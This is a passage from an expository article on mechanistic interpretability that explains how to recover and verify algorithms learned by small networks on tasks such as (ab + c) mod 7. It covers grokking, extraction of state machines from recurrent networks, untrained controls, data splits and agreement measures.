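# Recovering learned algorithms from small trained networks: checks, symbolic extraction and untrained controls

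## What it means to recover an algorithm from a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The developer then has a working program but no explanation of how it works. A large language model contains billions of these numbers, while a network that does small sums needs only thousands. For a few networks of that smaller size, researchers have managed to write down the procedure that training produced, as a formula or a short piece of code.

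Recovering an algorithm from a network means producing such a description, called a recovered program, together with evidence that it is true of the network. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of how a model computes its output through its internal values and parameters. They contrast it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs.

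### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Addition modulo 2 needs a network small enough to picture. "Modulo 2", or mod 2, means keeping only the remainder after division by 2, so that 1 + 1 gives 0. The network below takes two inputs, x and y, each of them 0 or 1. It passes them through a middle layer of two units (a hidden layer) to a single output:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

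ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The multipliers are the weights. The four leading into the hidden layer are all 1, and the two leading out of it are 1 and −2. The added constant −1 is a bias, and people usually count biases among the weights. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations, h₁ and h₂, depend on the input. A forward pass is the computation from input to output through the layers. For x = y = 1, it gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and an output of 0, as it should. For x = 1 and y = 0, it gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1.

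A person can choose these weights by hand, but training starts from random values. It runs forward passes on examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for many epochs, each a full pass through the examples. Many set-ups add a penalty on large weights, but otherwise the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't specify how the network should compute them.

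And there is more than one route, even here. A second network with the same layout does the same job:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)
h₂ = ReLU(y − x)
output = h₁ + h₂

The first network counts the ones and takes away 2 if it finds two of them. The second measures the distance between x and y. On all four inputs they give the same answer, though for x = y = 1 the hidden activations are 2 and 1 in one network and 0 and 0 in the other. (Feed both of them x = y = 0.5 and the agreement ends: the first outputs 1, the second 0. "The same function" always means the same on some stated set of inputs.)

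### One function, two algorithms

A slightly larger sum shows why this matters for recovery. Take

f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7,

where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 6, which makes 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible inputs. This is a composed function: it feeds the result of one simpler operation, multiplication, into another, addition. A network for it might have 21 inputs, seven on/off switches for each of the three numbers, and seven outputs, one score for each possible answer, with the highest score counting as the network's answer. Everything said about f here is illustration and not an experimental result.

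If a researcher trains a network on a function f, then f is the target function, but the network may compute a different one. Suppose f is ab + c and the network gets 340 of the 343 inputs right. The formula ab + c then describes the target exactly but agrees with the network on 99.1% of inputs.

A network can perform far better on its training examples than on unseen ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on most of the others, and its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Someone who tested the network early, on its training pairs alone, would have concluded that it had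 learned modular addition when it had learned something closer to a memorised list.

Even if the network gets all 343 inputs right, and so matches the target exactly, we still don't know which algorithm it uses. The obvious way to compute f is to compute m = ab and then add c. But when b is not zero, the network could also compute n = a + c/b and then multiply by b, since b(a + c/b) = ab + c. Division mod 7 works because 7 is prime, which means that every nonzero number can be multiplied by some number to leave remainder 1. For example, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 5.

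| Input (a, b, c) | m = ab | n = a + c/b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 3, 5) | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 0, 4) | 0 | undefined | 4 |

The quantities m and n are intermediate variables, meaning values a program computes on its way to the output. Changing c from 4 to 5 changes n but not m. The two are equal on 42 of the 294 inputs with nonzero b and differ on the other 252. On the 49 inputs where b is zero, n is undefined, so a network that used division would need a separate way to output c. A lookup table with 343 entries would also compute f perfectly, without any intermediate variables.

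Networks trained on plain modular addition do learn different procedures for the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) solve it with one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models can behave identically on a test while one relies on features that will generalise and the other on a shortcut that fails once conditions change.

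### Three questions for any claim of recovery

Suppose someone announces that a network computes f by forming ab and adding c. There are three things to ask.

1. Does the program match the network's outputs?
2. Are its steps the network's steps?
3. Would the method have reported the same thing for a network that learned nothing?

Matching a network's outputs is easy for 343 inputs. The formula must be compared with the network's outputs rather than the right answers, because a formula that corrects the network's mistakes is a worse description of it than one that reproduces them. The choice of inputs also matters, as the memorising network above shows.

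Perfect agreement on every input does not distinguish between m and n, so one has to look inside the network. Internal evidence can also mislead. Because m = f − c and n = f/b, any layer that carries the output along with the original inputs contains enough information to work out both m and n, even if the network got its answer from a lookup table. Finding ab in the activations therefore shows that ab is available there, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues give a similar general warning about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, and they reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that intervene on the internals and establish cause and effect. In the running example, this would mean an interchange intervention, which overwrites an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another and checks whether the output changes as the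 program predicts.

People most often forget to ask what the method would find in a network that learned nothing, perhaps because that question is about the method rather than the network. If a hidden layer has 2,000 units with random weights, some weighted sum of their activations will almost certainly equal ab mod 7 on all 343 inputs. Another will equal a + c/b wherever b is nonzero, and there will be one to match any column of 343 random numbers. A method that can search for such sums would therefore "find" the multiplication step in a network that has never seen an example. An untrained control is meant to catch this by applying the same extraction procedure to a network with the same architecture and random weights.

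### From state machines to modular addition

Researchers faced all three questions in the 1990s, when they tried to extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and feeds its hidden activations back in at every step. A finite-state machine has a limited set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol, and it accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated one way to extract a machine from a trained network, and Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on another.

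Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how good the extracted machines were. Their procedure divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which splits the space of activations into boxes (6,561 of them for eight units and q = 3). It starts in the box that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which box the network lands in. It repeats this from every new box until it finds no more. The boxes become the states of the machine, which a standard algorithm reduces to its smallest equivalent.

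The extracted machine depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different machines from a single network, at q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified the 1,000 training strings perfectly. Only the smallest was the machine that had generated the strings, and the other two made errors on new strings. They proposed taking the smallest machine that fits the training data, in the spirit of Occam's razor.

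As a way of finding the rule behind the data, this worked remarkably well. Networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified on average 4.59% of random strings of length 1,000, while the smallest consistent machines misclassified 0.02%. But read those figures as a test of whether the machine describes the network, and they say something less flattering. If one errs on 4.59% of strings and the other on 0.02%, they must disagree on more than 4% of them. The extraction had recovered the target function better than the network had learned it, which is a fine thing to have if you want the rule and a defect if you want to know what the network does. (With only 50 training strings, the smallest machines lost even their edge over the other candidates.)

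The sharpest criticism had come three years earlier, in 1993, when Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued that this kind of extraction can return machines that are illusions. In one example, Kolen started a network with three hidden units from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01, and within fifty steps they had spread across the whole region the network can reach. However finely we divide such a space into boxes, points that start in the same box end up in different ones. A box is therefore not a state as automata theory defines it, because two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs.

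Kolen's other example uses a spinning wheel instead of a network. An observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on the wheel is on the left or the right. Sequences collected from many wheels turning at different speeds form a language whose grammar belongs to a certain complexity class. If the observer divides the view into left, centre and right instead, the grammar moves into a more complex class. The wheels have not changed, so the added complexity comes from the observer.

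The argument about spreading points concerns networks that run for many steps. Kolen granted that clustering works for networks that pass an input through their layers once, and that an engineer who only wants a state machine, and plans to discard the network, need not care about its dynamics. The objection raised by the wheel example is harder to avoid, because any method that divides continuous activations into discrete values, such as the seven values of ab mod 7, has to show that the division comes from the network rather than the researcher.

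About a decade later, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková showed in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004) that recurrent networks with small random weights sort their activations into meaningful clusters before any training, and that these clusters correspond to the most recent input symbols. A related paper, *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that one can therefore readily extract finite memory machines, whose state depends only on the last few symbols, from untrained networks. Extraction had relied on such clusters, but after this result finding them could no longer count by itself as evidence of learning.

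In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a network they had trained to do modular addition. They found that it turns each number into a rotation and adds by combining rotations around a circle. They supported this claim by examining the weights and activations and by deleting parts of the computation to see what broke. Nobody had designed the network's procedure for addition, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of how much a network's solution can differ from the one a person would choose. The paper also describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. When a test fails, researchers go back and improve the parts or the hypotheses.

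### Why the networks are small

A function like f has so few inputs that one can check the recovered program on all of them. A laptop can run all 343 almost instantly, which gives the exact agreement between program and network instead of an estimate. Modular addition with modulus 113 has 12,769 pairs of inputs, still few enough that Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every pair they had held back from training. Omlin and Giles worked with strings, which can be of any length, so they tested every string up to length 15, about 65,000 of them, and random samples of longer strings, on which their networks did worst. A language model has too many possible inputs to test except by sampling.

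Small tasks also help with the other questions, though less decisively. A researcher who knows the target exactly can list the candidate algorithms, including m and n, and work out in advance the inputs on which they differ. Training a second network, or generating fifty random ones for comparison, takes very little compute.

But success on such tasks may not carry over to larger models. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, on a simple task that the network solved with a single circuit, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder problems.

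## Choosing a composed arithmetic task and training the networks

Because researchers set these small tasks, they can pick ones that make the later checks informative. The example is again (ab + c) mod 7, and all the counts given for it come from arithmetic, not from trained networks.

### Inputs to list or inputs to sample

A researcher can check a program for f on all 343 inputs. If a, b and c were real numbers, the researcher could only test a sample. Finding no disagreement on 10,000 random inputs would put the true disagreement rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. The researcher would also have to decide how close two outputs must be to count as equal. Real-valued inputs also have advantages. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, suits smooth functions, and the researcher can test the network on numbers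 outside its training range to see where its outputs differ from the formula's.

A finite set of inputs can also be too large to list. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained models to compute a to the power b, mod c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. That allows about 10¹⁴ inputs, so they had to sample. When they drew a and b uniformly, the trained model got 13.17% of a test set right. When they drew small values far more often than large ones, it got 80.39%. The target function was the same, but anyone trying to recover a program would have had two very different networks to explain.

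The modulus also matters, because multiplication can lose information when the modulus is composite. For example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both equal 2 mod 6. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies such cases because most earlier analyses covered only invertible operations. With a prime modulus, multiplying by zero is the only step that loses information.

Seven is a convenient prime for working by hand, but a real experiment would probably need a larger one. With modulus 7, a network could compute f with two tables of 49 entries each, one for ab and one for adding c. A single table of answers would need 343 entries, 3.5 times as many as the two tables together. With modulus 113, the two tables have 25,538 entries in total and the single table has about 1.44 million, so composing the two steps saves far more. A computer can still run all of those inputs.

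### Encoding, depth and width

Encoding each number as seven on/off inputs gives the network no information about order or size, such as that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Any arithmetic structure later found inside the network therefore can't have come from the encoding. Larger numbers need another scheme, usually digits, and the encoding then influences what the network learns. Africa and colleagues wrote their numbers in four bases and found that the models did clearly better with bases 1000 and 999 than with the primes 1013 and 1279.

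A transformer needs position information when the order of its inputs matters, as it does in subtraction and in ab + c, where c plays a different role from a and b. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained transformers on modular addition, subtraction and multiplication, and included learned position information so that the network could distinguish (a, b) from (b, a).

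One hidden layer is enough to compute f, but not to form ab in that layer and add c afterwards. Only weighted sums follow the hidden layer, and no weighted sum of switches for ab and switches for c gives the right answer the highest score every time. (Addition mod 2 is the simplest case, and it is why the two small networks drawn earlier needed a hidden layer.) A researcher who hopes to find ab as a separate step should therefore allow at least two hidden layers. The second layer makes the two-step solution possible, but the network may not use it.

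Width has the opposite effect, because a wide layer has room for a lookup table. The layer can give each of the 343 inputs its own hidden unit that computes ReLU(s − 2), where s counts how many of that input's three switches are on. The unit outputs 1 for its own input and 0 for all others, so the next layer only has to map each unit to the right answer. Narrower layers rule out this particular table, though a small network isn't necessarily easy to understand. The research group ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on algorithmic tasks, as a set of hard test cases for interpretability.

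### Which inputs to hold back

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) follows the original 2022 grokking experiment, which used a random half of all pairs x + y mod 97 for training and the other half for testing. Hampton and colleagues trained on only 30% of the pairs.

A random split leaks answers into the training set when swapping two variables doesn't change the result. In the running example, f(a, b, c) = f(b, a, c), and 294 of the 343 inputs have a different input as their mirror image, with a and b swapped. If 70% of the inputs go into training at random, about 70% of the held-out inputs that have a mirror image will have it in the training set. A network that has learned the symmetry can answer those from memory. This is a realistic worry, since *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) found hints that small networks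 learn the commutativity of modular arithmetic. Putting both orders on the same side of the split prevents the leak.

To test whether the network has learned to multiply, the researcher has to hold back the pairs (2, 3) and (3, 2) with all seven values of c. If only (2, 3, 4) is held back and the network trains on (2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 6), it can memorize the product of 2 and 3 and still answer the held-out question, provided it has learned to add. Modulus 7 has only 28 pairs to learn multiplication from if order doesn't count, which is another reason to prefer a larger prime.

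### How many networks to train

A random seed determines a network's starting weights. It helps to use a separate seed for the data split, because if one seed controls both, researchers can't tell whether a difference between runs comes from the starting weights or the data. Hampton and colleagues fixed the split in their standard experiments.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten training set-ups with five seeds each. The time a network took to generalise typically varied by about 8% between seeds in the same set-up. In one set-up near the boundary where grokking stops happening, it varied by 18%, and chance could decide whether the network generalised within the 150,000 steps allowed.

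For recovery, it matters more whether different seeds lead to different algorithms, as they can on modular addition, where networks can learn the Clock or Pizza algorithm. If each run has a one-in-five chance of learning a second algorithm, the chance that no run learns it is about a third with five runs and about 3.5% with fifteen.

New seeds also protect researchers from fooling themselves, because an extraction procedure that is repeatedly adjusted on one network will end up working on that network, whether or not it works on others. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) avoided the equivalent problem for a measure of when grokking happens by fixing the measure on fifteen runs before starting fifteen more with new seeds. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) used fewer runs, choosing the settings on one or two seeds and then adding eight or nine new ones. The paper warns that this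 falls short of an evaluation specified in advance.

### What the intermediate variable must not be

An intermediate variable is worth looking for only if finding it would tell us something. Two kinds of task fail here.

In a² + c, the intermediate a² depends only on a, so any layer that carries a also carries a², whether or not the network squared it. In ab + 3, the intermediate ab is always the output minus 3, so any layer that carries the answer also carries ab. Interventions don't help with ab + 3 either, because replacing ab with its value from another run should have the same effect as replacing the whole answer.

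The running example does well on both counts. Knowing a alone barely helps to guess ab. The product is 0 for 13 of the 49 pairs, so someone who always guesses 0 is right 26.5% of the time, and someone who knows a can do no better. The output alone doesn't help at all: each of the seven outputs comes from 49 inputs, and in every case 13 of them have ab = 0 and six have each of the other values. (The output together with c does give ab, which is unavoidable when the last step is an addition.)

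An intervention can therefore distinguish ab from the answer. The inputs (1, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 4) both give 3. If we run the first input and replace its product, 3, with the second input's product, 6, the program predicts an output of 6 + 0 = 6. Replacing the first input's answer with the second's would leave the output at 3.

The rival intermediate n = a + c/b also nearly passes. No single input narrows down its value, but when the output is 0 and b is nonzero, n must also be 0, so those cases can't distinguish n from the answer.

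Many composed tasks in the literature would fail. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) lists language-model tasks such as doubling a number and adding 10, where the intermediate value depends on the only input and can be worked out from the output. The paper also notes that its tasks can be solved in a second way. For instance, adding 10 and then doubling gives the same result as doubling and then adding 20.

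A network may represent even a well-chosen intermediate value in an unexpected form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer trained on ab mod 113 that represents each nonzero number as a power of a fixed number, so it can multiply by adding exponents. Mod 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If a network for ab + c worked like this, its first step might produce the exponent for ab rather than ab itself, and it would have to convert back before adding c.

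### Looking up variables and adding them

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) is the fullest study of a small network on a composed arithmetic task. Each input line assigns values to some of twelve variables and ends with a sum containing zero, one or two of them. The network has to give the sum mod 59. For the line "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", it has to find the value of b before it can add 19 and answer 36.

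The network is a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. The second layer also has an MLP, an ordinary hidden layer of 512 units. Exoo and colleagues left the MLP out of the first layer because the task didn't need it, and this makes the network much easier to analyse.

They held back about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c=1, c+3" was missing too. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum. The trained network scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions. In further runs, the network needed about a quarter of all number pairs to generalise on plain sums, and roughly one two-variable sum for every five plain ones to generalise on two-variable sums.

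The network looks up the numbers and adds them in different places. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of the variable in front of it, while the final position picks up the names of the variables in the sum. In the second layer, the final position copies the numbers labelled with those names, and the MLP then adds them.

Several measurements support this account:

- Just before the MLP, the activations at the final position were nearly identical in direction to the sum of two vectors, one for each number to be added (a cosine similarity close to 1). With randomly shuffled numbers the similarity was much lower.
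- Lines that asked for the same sum, one with variables and one with plain numbers, gave similar activations at that point. Lines that asked for different sums did not.
- Linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some quantity, could not predict the network's answer before the MLP but could after it.
- When the researchers bypassed the lookup and fed the two number vectors straight into the MLP, it added correctly for 99.94% of all pairs, which amounts to about two errors in 3,481.

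The last result is the strongest because it shows that this part of the network can add without the rest. The shuffled baseline confirms that the attention head looks up the right two numbers, but it doesn't test the addition. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of what it copies, so if it copies the right numbers, its output will almost certainly be highly similar to their sum. The baseline is also not an untrained control, because all the shuffling takes place within one trained network.

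Training also went in stages. The network learned plain addition in the first 5,000 steps, and its accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Until about step 14,500, it still failed whenever the variable b came second in the sum, an arrangement it had never seen in training. A second run went through the same stages at different times, but struggled mainly when the variable k came first. The detailed analysis covers only one run, though Exoo and colleagues expect it to hold for others.

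The task only partly meets the conditions above. The output doesn't determine either of the two numbers, but the intermediate variable, the value of b, already appears in the input as the symbol 17. The network has to work out which symbol to copy and never has to compute a new number before the final step. So *Assign and Add* is good evidence that a small network can learn to retrieve a value and pass it to a separate adder. It is still an open question whether a network would compute a product and then add to it.

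### An earlier study with ordinary arithmetic

Five years earlier, in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) looked for computed intermediate values in two much larger transformers, with 44 and 49 million parameters. Four of the team had co-written the 2019 study that trained these models on 112 million school-style maths problems. Russin and colleagues created roughly 200 new problems for each of six forms of expression, including x₁ + x₂ × x₃ and (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, with single digits as inputs and whole numbers from 0 to 20 as answers.

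They reasoned that if the activations at the "+" in (x₁ + x₂)/x₃ encode the sum, then problems with similar sums should have similar activations there. So they measured how well distances between activations correlated with differences between partial results. Over all six forms, the correlation was about 0.31 in both models. When they compared each operator's activations with the result of a different operator in the same problem, the correlation fell to 0.12 in one model and 0.17 in the other. They concluded that the models do something between looking up whole problems in a table and evaluating them fully step by step.

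One of the six forms, x₁ + x₂ × x₃, is the running example without the modulus, and its results are the least encouraging. The correlation between the "×" activations and the product was 0.132 in the model that solved 92% of these problems and 0.251 in the model that solved 38%, so a stronger correlation evidently didn't go with better answers.

Ordinary arithmetic also makes such correlations hard to interpret. If x₁ is a single digit, the product is at most 9 less than the answer, so activations that encode only the answer will correlate with the product too. Comparing with other operators only partly corrects for this. With arithmetic mod 7 the problem disappears, because the answer alone gives no information about ab.

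### Memorised answers

A network that has only memorised its training inputs scores near chance on the rest. Uniform guessing gets f right one time in seven, or 14.3%, but a network can score higher without fully computing f. One that ignores a and b and repeats c is right on 91 of the 343 inputs, or 26.5%. One that repeats c when a or b is zero, and answers c + 1 otherwise, reaches 38.8%.

The check works only on the network's raw answers. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this for addition mod 113, using a lookup table in place of a trained network. The table stores 3,830 training pairs and outputs zeros for the other 8,939, so its held-out accuracy is at chance, about 0.9%. The paper then applies a filter that averages outputs over all pairs with the same sum, as a researcher might do to bring out hidden structure.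 Held-out accuracy rises to 100% because the filter itself does the addition when it groups pairs by sum. Each sum has at least one pair in the training set, and the averaging spreads that pair's memorised answer to the others.

Partial memorisation is harder to spot, but breaking the accuracy down helps. Africa and colleagues found that overall accuracy rose in steps, each due to a few related moduli. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from 20% to 100%. For a network trained on f, separate scores would be useful for inputs with a zero among a and b, products the network has seen with another c, and products it has never seen. Near the grokking boundary, the same set-up may produce networks that generalise with some seeds and networks that only memorise with others, in which case the average over runs would not describe either group.

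### Steps that merge

A network can also generalise perfectly without having an intermediate variable to find. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (October 2026) trains a transformer on a composed task in which the input contains a number x and two instructions, each of which stands for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8. The obvious program applies one instruction and then the other, but since each instruction adds a positive or negative constant, the network could instead combine them into a single shift and apply that to x, without computing the number in between.

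The design detects one version of this by keeping the combination of −2 and −8 out of training in both orders. A network that had stored one shift for each of the 14 combinations it saw would fail on the other two. But a network that adds the two instructions together would pass every test, so held-out accuracy could not distinguish it from one that follows them step by step. Different seeds might well learn different solutions with equal scores, and one would have to inspect the networks to find out. Multiplying by b and adding c can't be combined this simply, which is a good reason to build the task from two different operations.

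Another paper from the same month, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), starts from a network trained on several operations at once. It extracts the parts responsible for squaring, multiplying and adding, and connects them to compute a² + ab. They can be connected in two ways, since a² + ab = a(a + b), and at two settings of the sparsity penalty both versions did at least as well as the full network. The intermediate values are known to exist here because the researchers wired the parts together, but that doesn't tell us which route, if either, a network would take if it learned a² + ab by itself.

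One can also train a network to compute a chosen intermediate result. A University of Chicago team's two-layer model failed completely at multiplication until they added a second training goal, predicting the running sums. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a small transformer to apply two operators in sequence to 6-bit numbers, with one of the 49 operator pairs held out. When the training data no longer showed the intermediate result, accuracy on the unseen pair roughly halved. Such networks would be a good test of an extraction method, which should find a deliberately trained step, but they can't show that intermediates arise on their own.

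### Shortcuts that score well

Sometimes an easier rule than the intended one gives the right answers on all the collected data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example with images. One handwritten digit acts as a pointer: if it is below 5, the digit on the left determines the answer, and otherwise the digit on the right does. In some of the data, each digit's colour matched its size, so a network could use the colour and ignore the shape. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits so that colour and shape could disagree, the networks departed from the intended rule 26% of the time. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the held-out images had the same colours, and retraining with new seeds would fail to reveal it for the same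 reason.

Arithmetic tested on a complete list of inputs largely avoids this problem, because a rule that gives the right answer on all 343 inputs is a different algorithm for f, not a shortcut. The problem can return when researchers test only a sample, as Africa and colleagues found with one of their models partway through training. The model output 19 on all 10,012 test samples whose right answer was 91, but those samples contained only 512 different inputs, repeated many times. When the researchers removed the duplicates and drew more inputs, the most common wrong answer became 1, and the model output 19 only for the frequent inputs. A program recovered from the first test would have included a rule that holds for only a small part of the domain.

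## Checking a recovered program against the forward pass

Suppose a researcher has trained a network on f(a, b, c) = (ab + c) mod 7 and now has a candidate program that may describe it. Wherever the program came from, the check runs the same way:

1. Freeze the weights at the numerical precision that the final scores will use.
2. Run the network and the program on the same inputs.
3. Compare the answers they choose, and then the raw scores behind those answers.
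4. List every input on which they disagree and look for a pattern.

The usual summary is agreement, the share of inputs on which the recovered program and the forward pass give the same answer. It is easy to compute, but readers can easily overrate it.

### Precision and raw scores

Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then run it with 16-bit or even 4-bit ones, and the rounding produces a slightly different network. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) measured this difference in a small vision-language model that does pencil-and-paper arithmetic one step at a time. The margin at each step is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. In an early version, rounding to 4 bits moved some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which turned confident right answers into confident wrong ones. In the final version, the smallest margin was 3.96 with 32-bit numbers and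 3.02 with 16-bit numbers on a laptop. Running several inputs at once instead of one by one also shifted some scores, by at most 1.09. Testing a program extracted from the 32-bit weights on a 4-bit copy therefore compares it with a different network from the one it describes.

Comparing scores is a stricter test than comparing answers, because two networks can choose the same answers and still have very different scores. For each input, f produces seven scores. Adding the same number to all seven doesn't change the differences between them, so it makes sense to subtract their average before measuring the typical error and the largest error.

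The largest error is useful because of a small theorem in *Sketchpad*. If two computations give scores that differ by at most τ, and the margin in one of them is more than 2τ, both choose the same answer. With a margin of 3.02, the answer stays the same if every score changes by less than 1.51. Mohsenvand needed the theorem for rounding errors, but it holds whatever causes the difference. If a recovered program predicts every score to within 0.5 and the network's smallest margin is 1.2, they choose the same answer on every input.

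Many recovered programs output only an answer and no scores, so this comparison can't be made for them. That matters when the network gets all 343 inputs right, because the plain formula ab + c then already matches every answer, and comparing answers can't test a program any further.

### All inputs or a sample

For f, a check can cover all 343 inputs. When there are too many inputs to list, a random sample can bound the disagreement rate. If the program and the network disagree on a share p of inputs, then n independent draws show no disagreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 samples without a disagreement put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For f, only 43 more runs would be enough to test every input and find the exact rate. If the program and the network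 disagreed on ten of the 343 inputs, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about one time in twenty.

Some papers give slightly higher limits for the same kind of result. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (Gupta and LaGrow, 2026) reports 0 successes in 3,776 attempts to recover one type of formula and gives an upper limit of 0.10%, where 3/n would give 0.08%. The paper uses a two-sided interval, which puts 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5% and so replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

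Checking a finite list of cases occasionally covers infinitely many inputs. Mohsenvand's model reads the written sum through a three-cell window, while ordinary code moves the window and writes down the model's output. There are only 2,446 possible views across all the operations, and nothing else passes from one step to the next, so a model that is right on every view is right on sums of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and checking every view took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. The guarantee assumes that the surrounding code is correct and gives the model only views on the list, which the Lean proof does not cover.

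However, the paper also shows that if each step can read the steps before it, then for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on a longer run. Recurrent networks in the 1990s had much the same problem, since testing them on every short string could not establish how they would behave on long ones.

### The target function as the baseline

If a network errs on 10 of the 343 inputs, the target formula ab + c agrees with it on the other 333, or 97.1%. We knew that formula before training, so if an extraction method returns it, we learn only the network's accuracy.

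This makes 97.1% the zero point of the scale. A program that agrees on 340 inputs scores 99.1%, which sounds like a small improvement on an already excellent result, but it has removed seven of the ten disagreements that were there to remove. I​t is better to report "seven of ten" next to the percentage, because the percentage alone mostly reflects how well training went. (A program that always outputs the same number also gets some agreement for free. That matters most for untrained networks, and the controls for them have to correct for it.)

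A recovered program can beat that baseline only by reproducing some of the ten errors. Suppose three of them are scattered and the other seven occur on the inputs (6, 6, c), one for each value of c, where the network outputs c instead of c + 1. Since 6 × 6 = 36 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, the network behaves as if its multiplication table had 0 for 6 × 6.

| Program | Inputs in agreement | Share |
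|---|---|---|
| ab + c | 333 | 97.1% |
| ab + c, but with 6 × 6 = 0 | 340 | 99.1% |
| The same, with three listed exceptions | 343 | 100% |

The program in the last row agrees perfectly with the network but is hardly a better explanation than the one above it. The researcher copied its three exceptions from the network, and any program can reach 100% with enough copied exceptions. A rough way to compare explanations is to count the bits needed to specify them. Specifying one of 343 inputs and one of six wrong answers takes about 11 bits, so listing seven errors takes about 77. Changing one of the 49 entries in a multiplication table takes about 8 bits and accounts for all seven errors. The changed entry also makes predictions. Someone who has seen the network fail on (6, 6, 0), (6, 6, 1) and (6, 6, 2) can write the rule, then check whether it predicts the network's other four wrong answers.

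Errors can hint at the algorithm, which correct answers cannot do. Errors at a fixed a and b suggest a faulty ab. A network that computes n = a + c/b and then multiplies by b would fail differently. If it had the product of n = 1 and b = 3 wrong, it would err on (0, 3, 3), (1, 3, 0), (2, 3, 4), (3, 3, 1), (4, 3, 5), (5, 3, 2) and (6, 3, 6). In all of these, b is 3 and the correct answer is 3, while a and c each take every value from 0 to 6. These patterns are only hints, because a lookup table could fail on either set by accident, and real errors may well be less regular than these invented ones.

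### Matching the form as well as the numbers

A program can have perfect agreement and still be needlessly long. For every whole number a, a⁷ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 7, so (a⁷b + c) mod 7 matches f = (ab + c) mod 7 on all 343 inputs, and comparing answers cannot favour the shorter formula.

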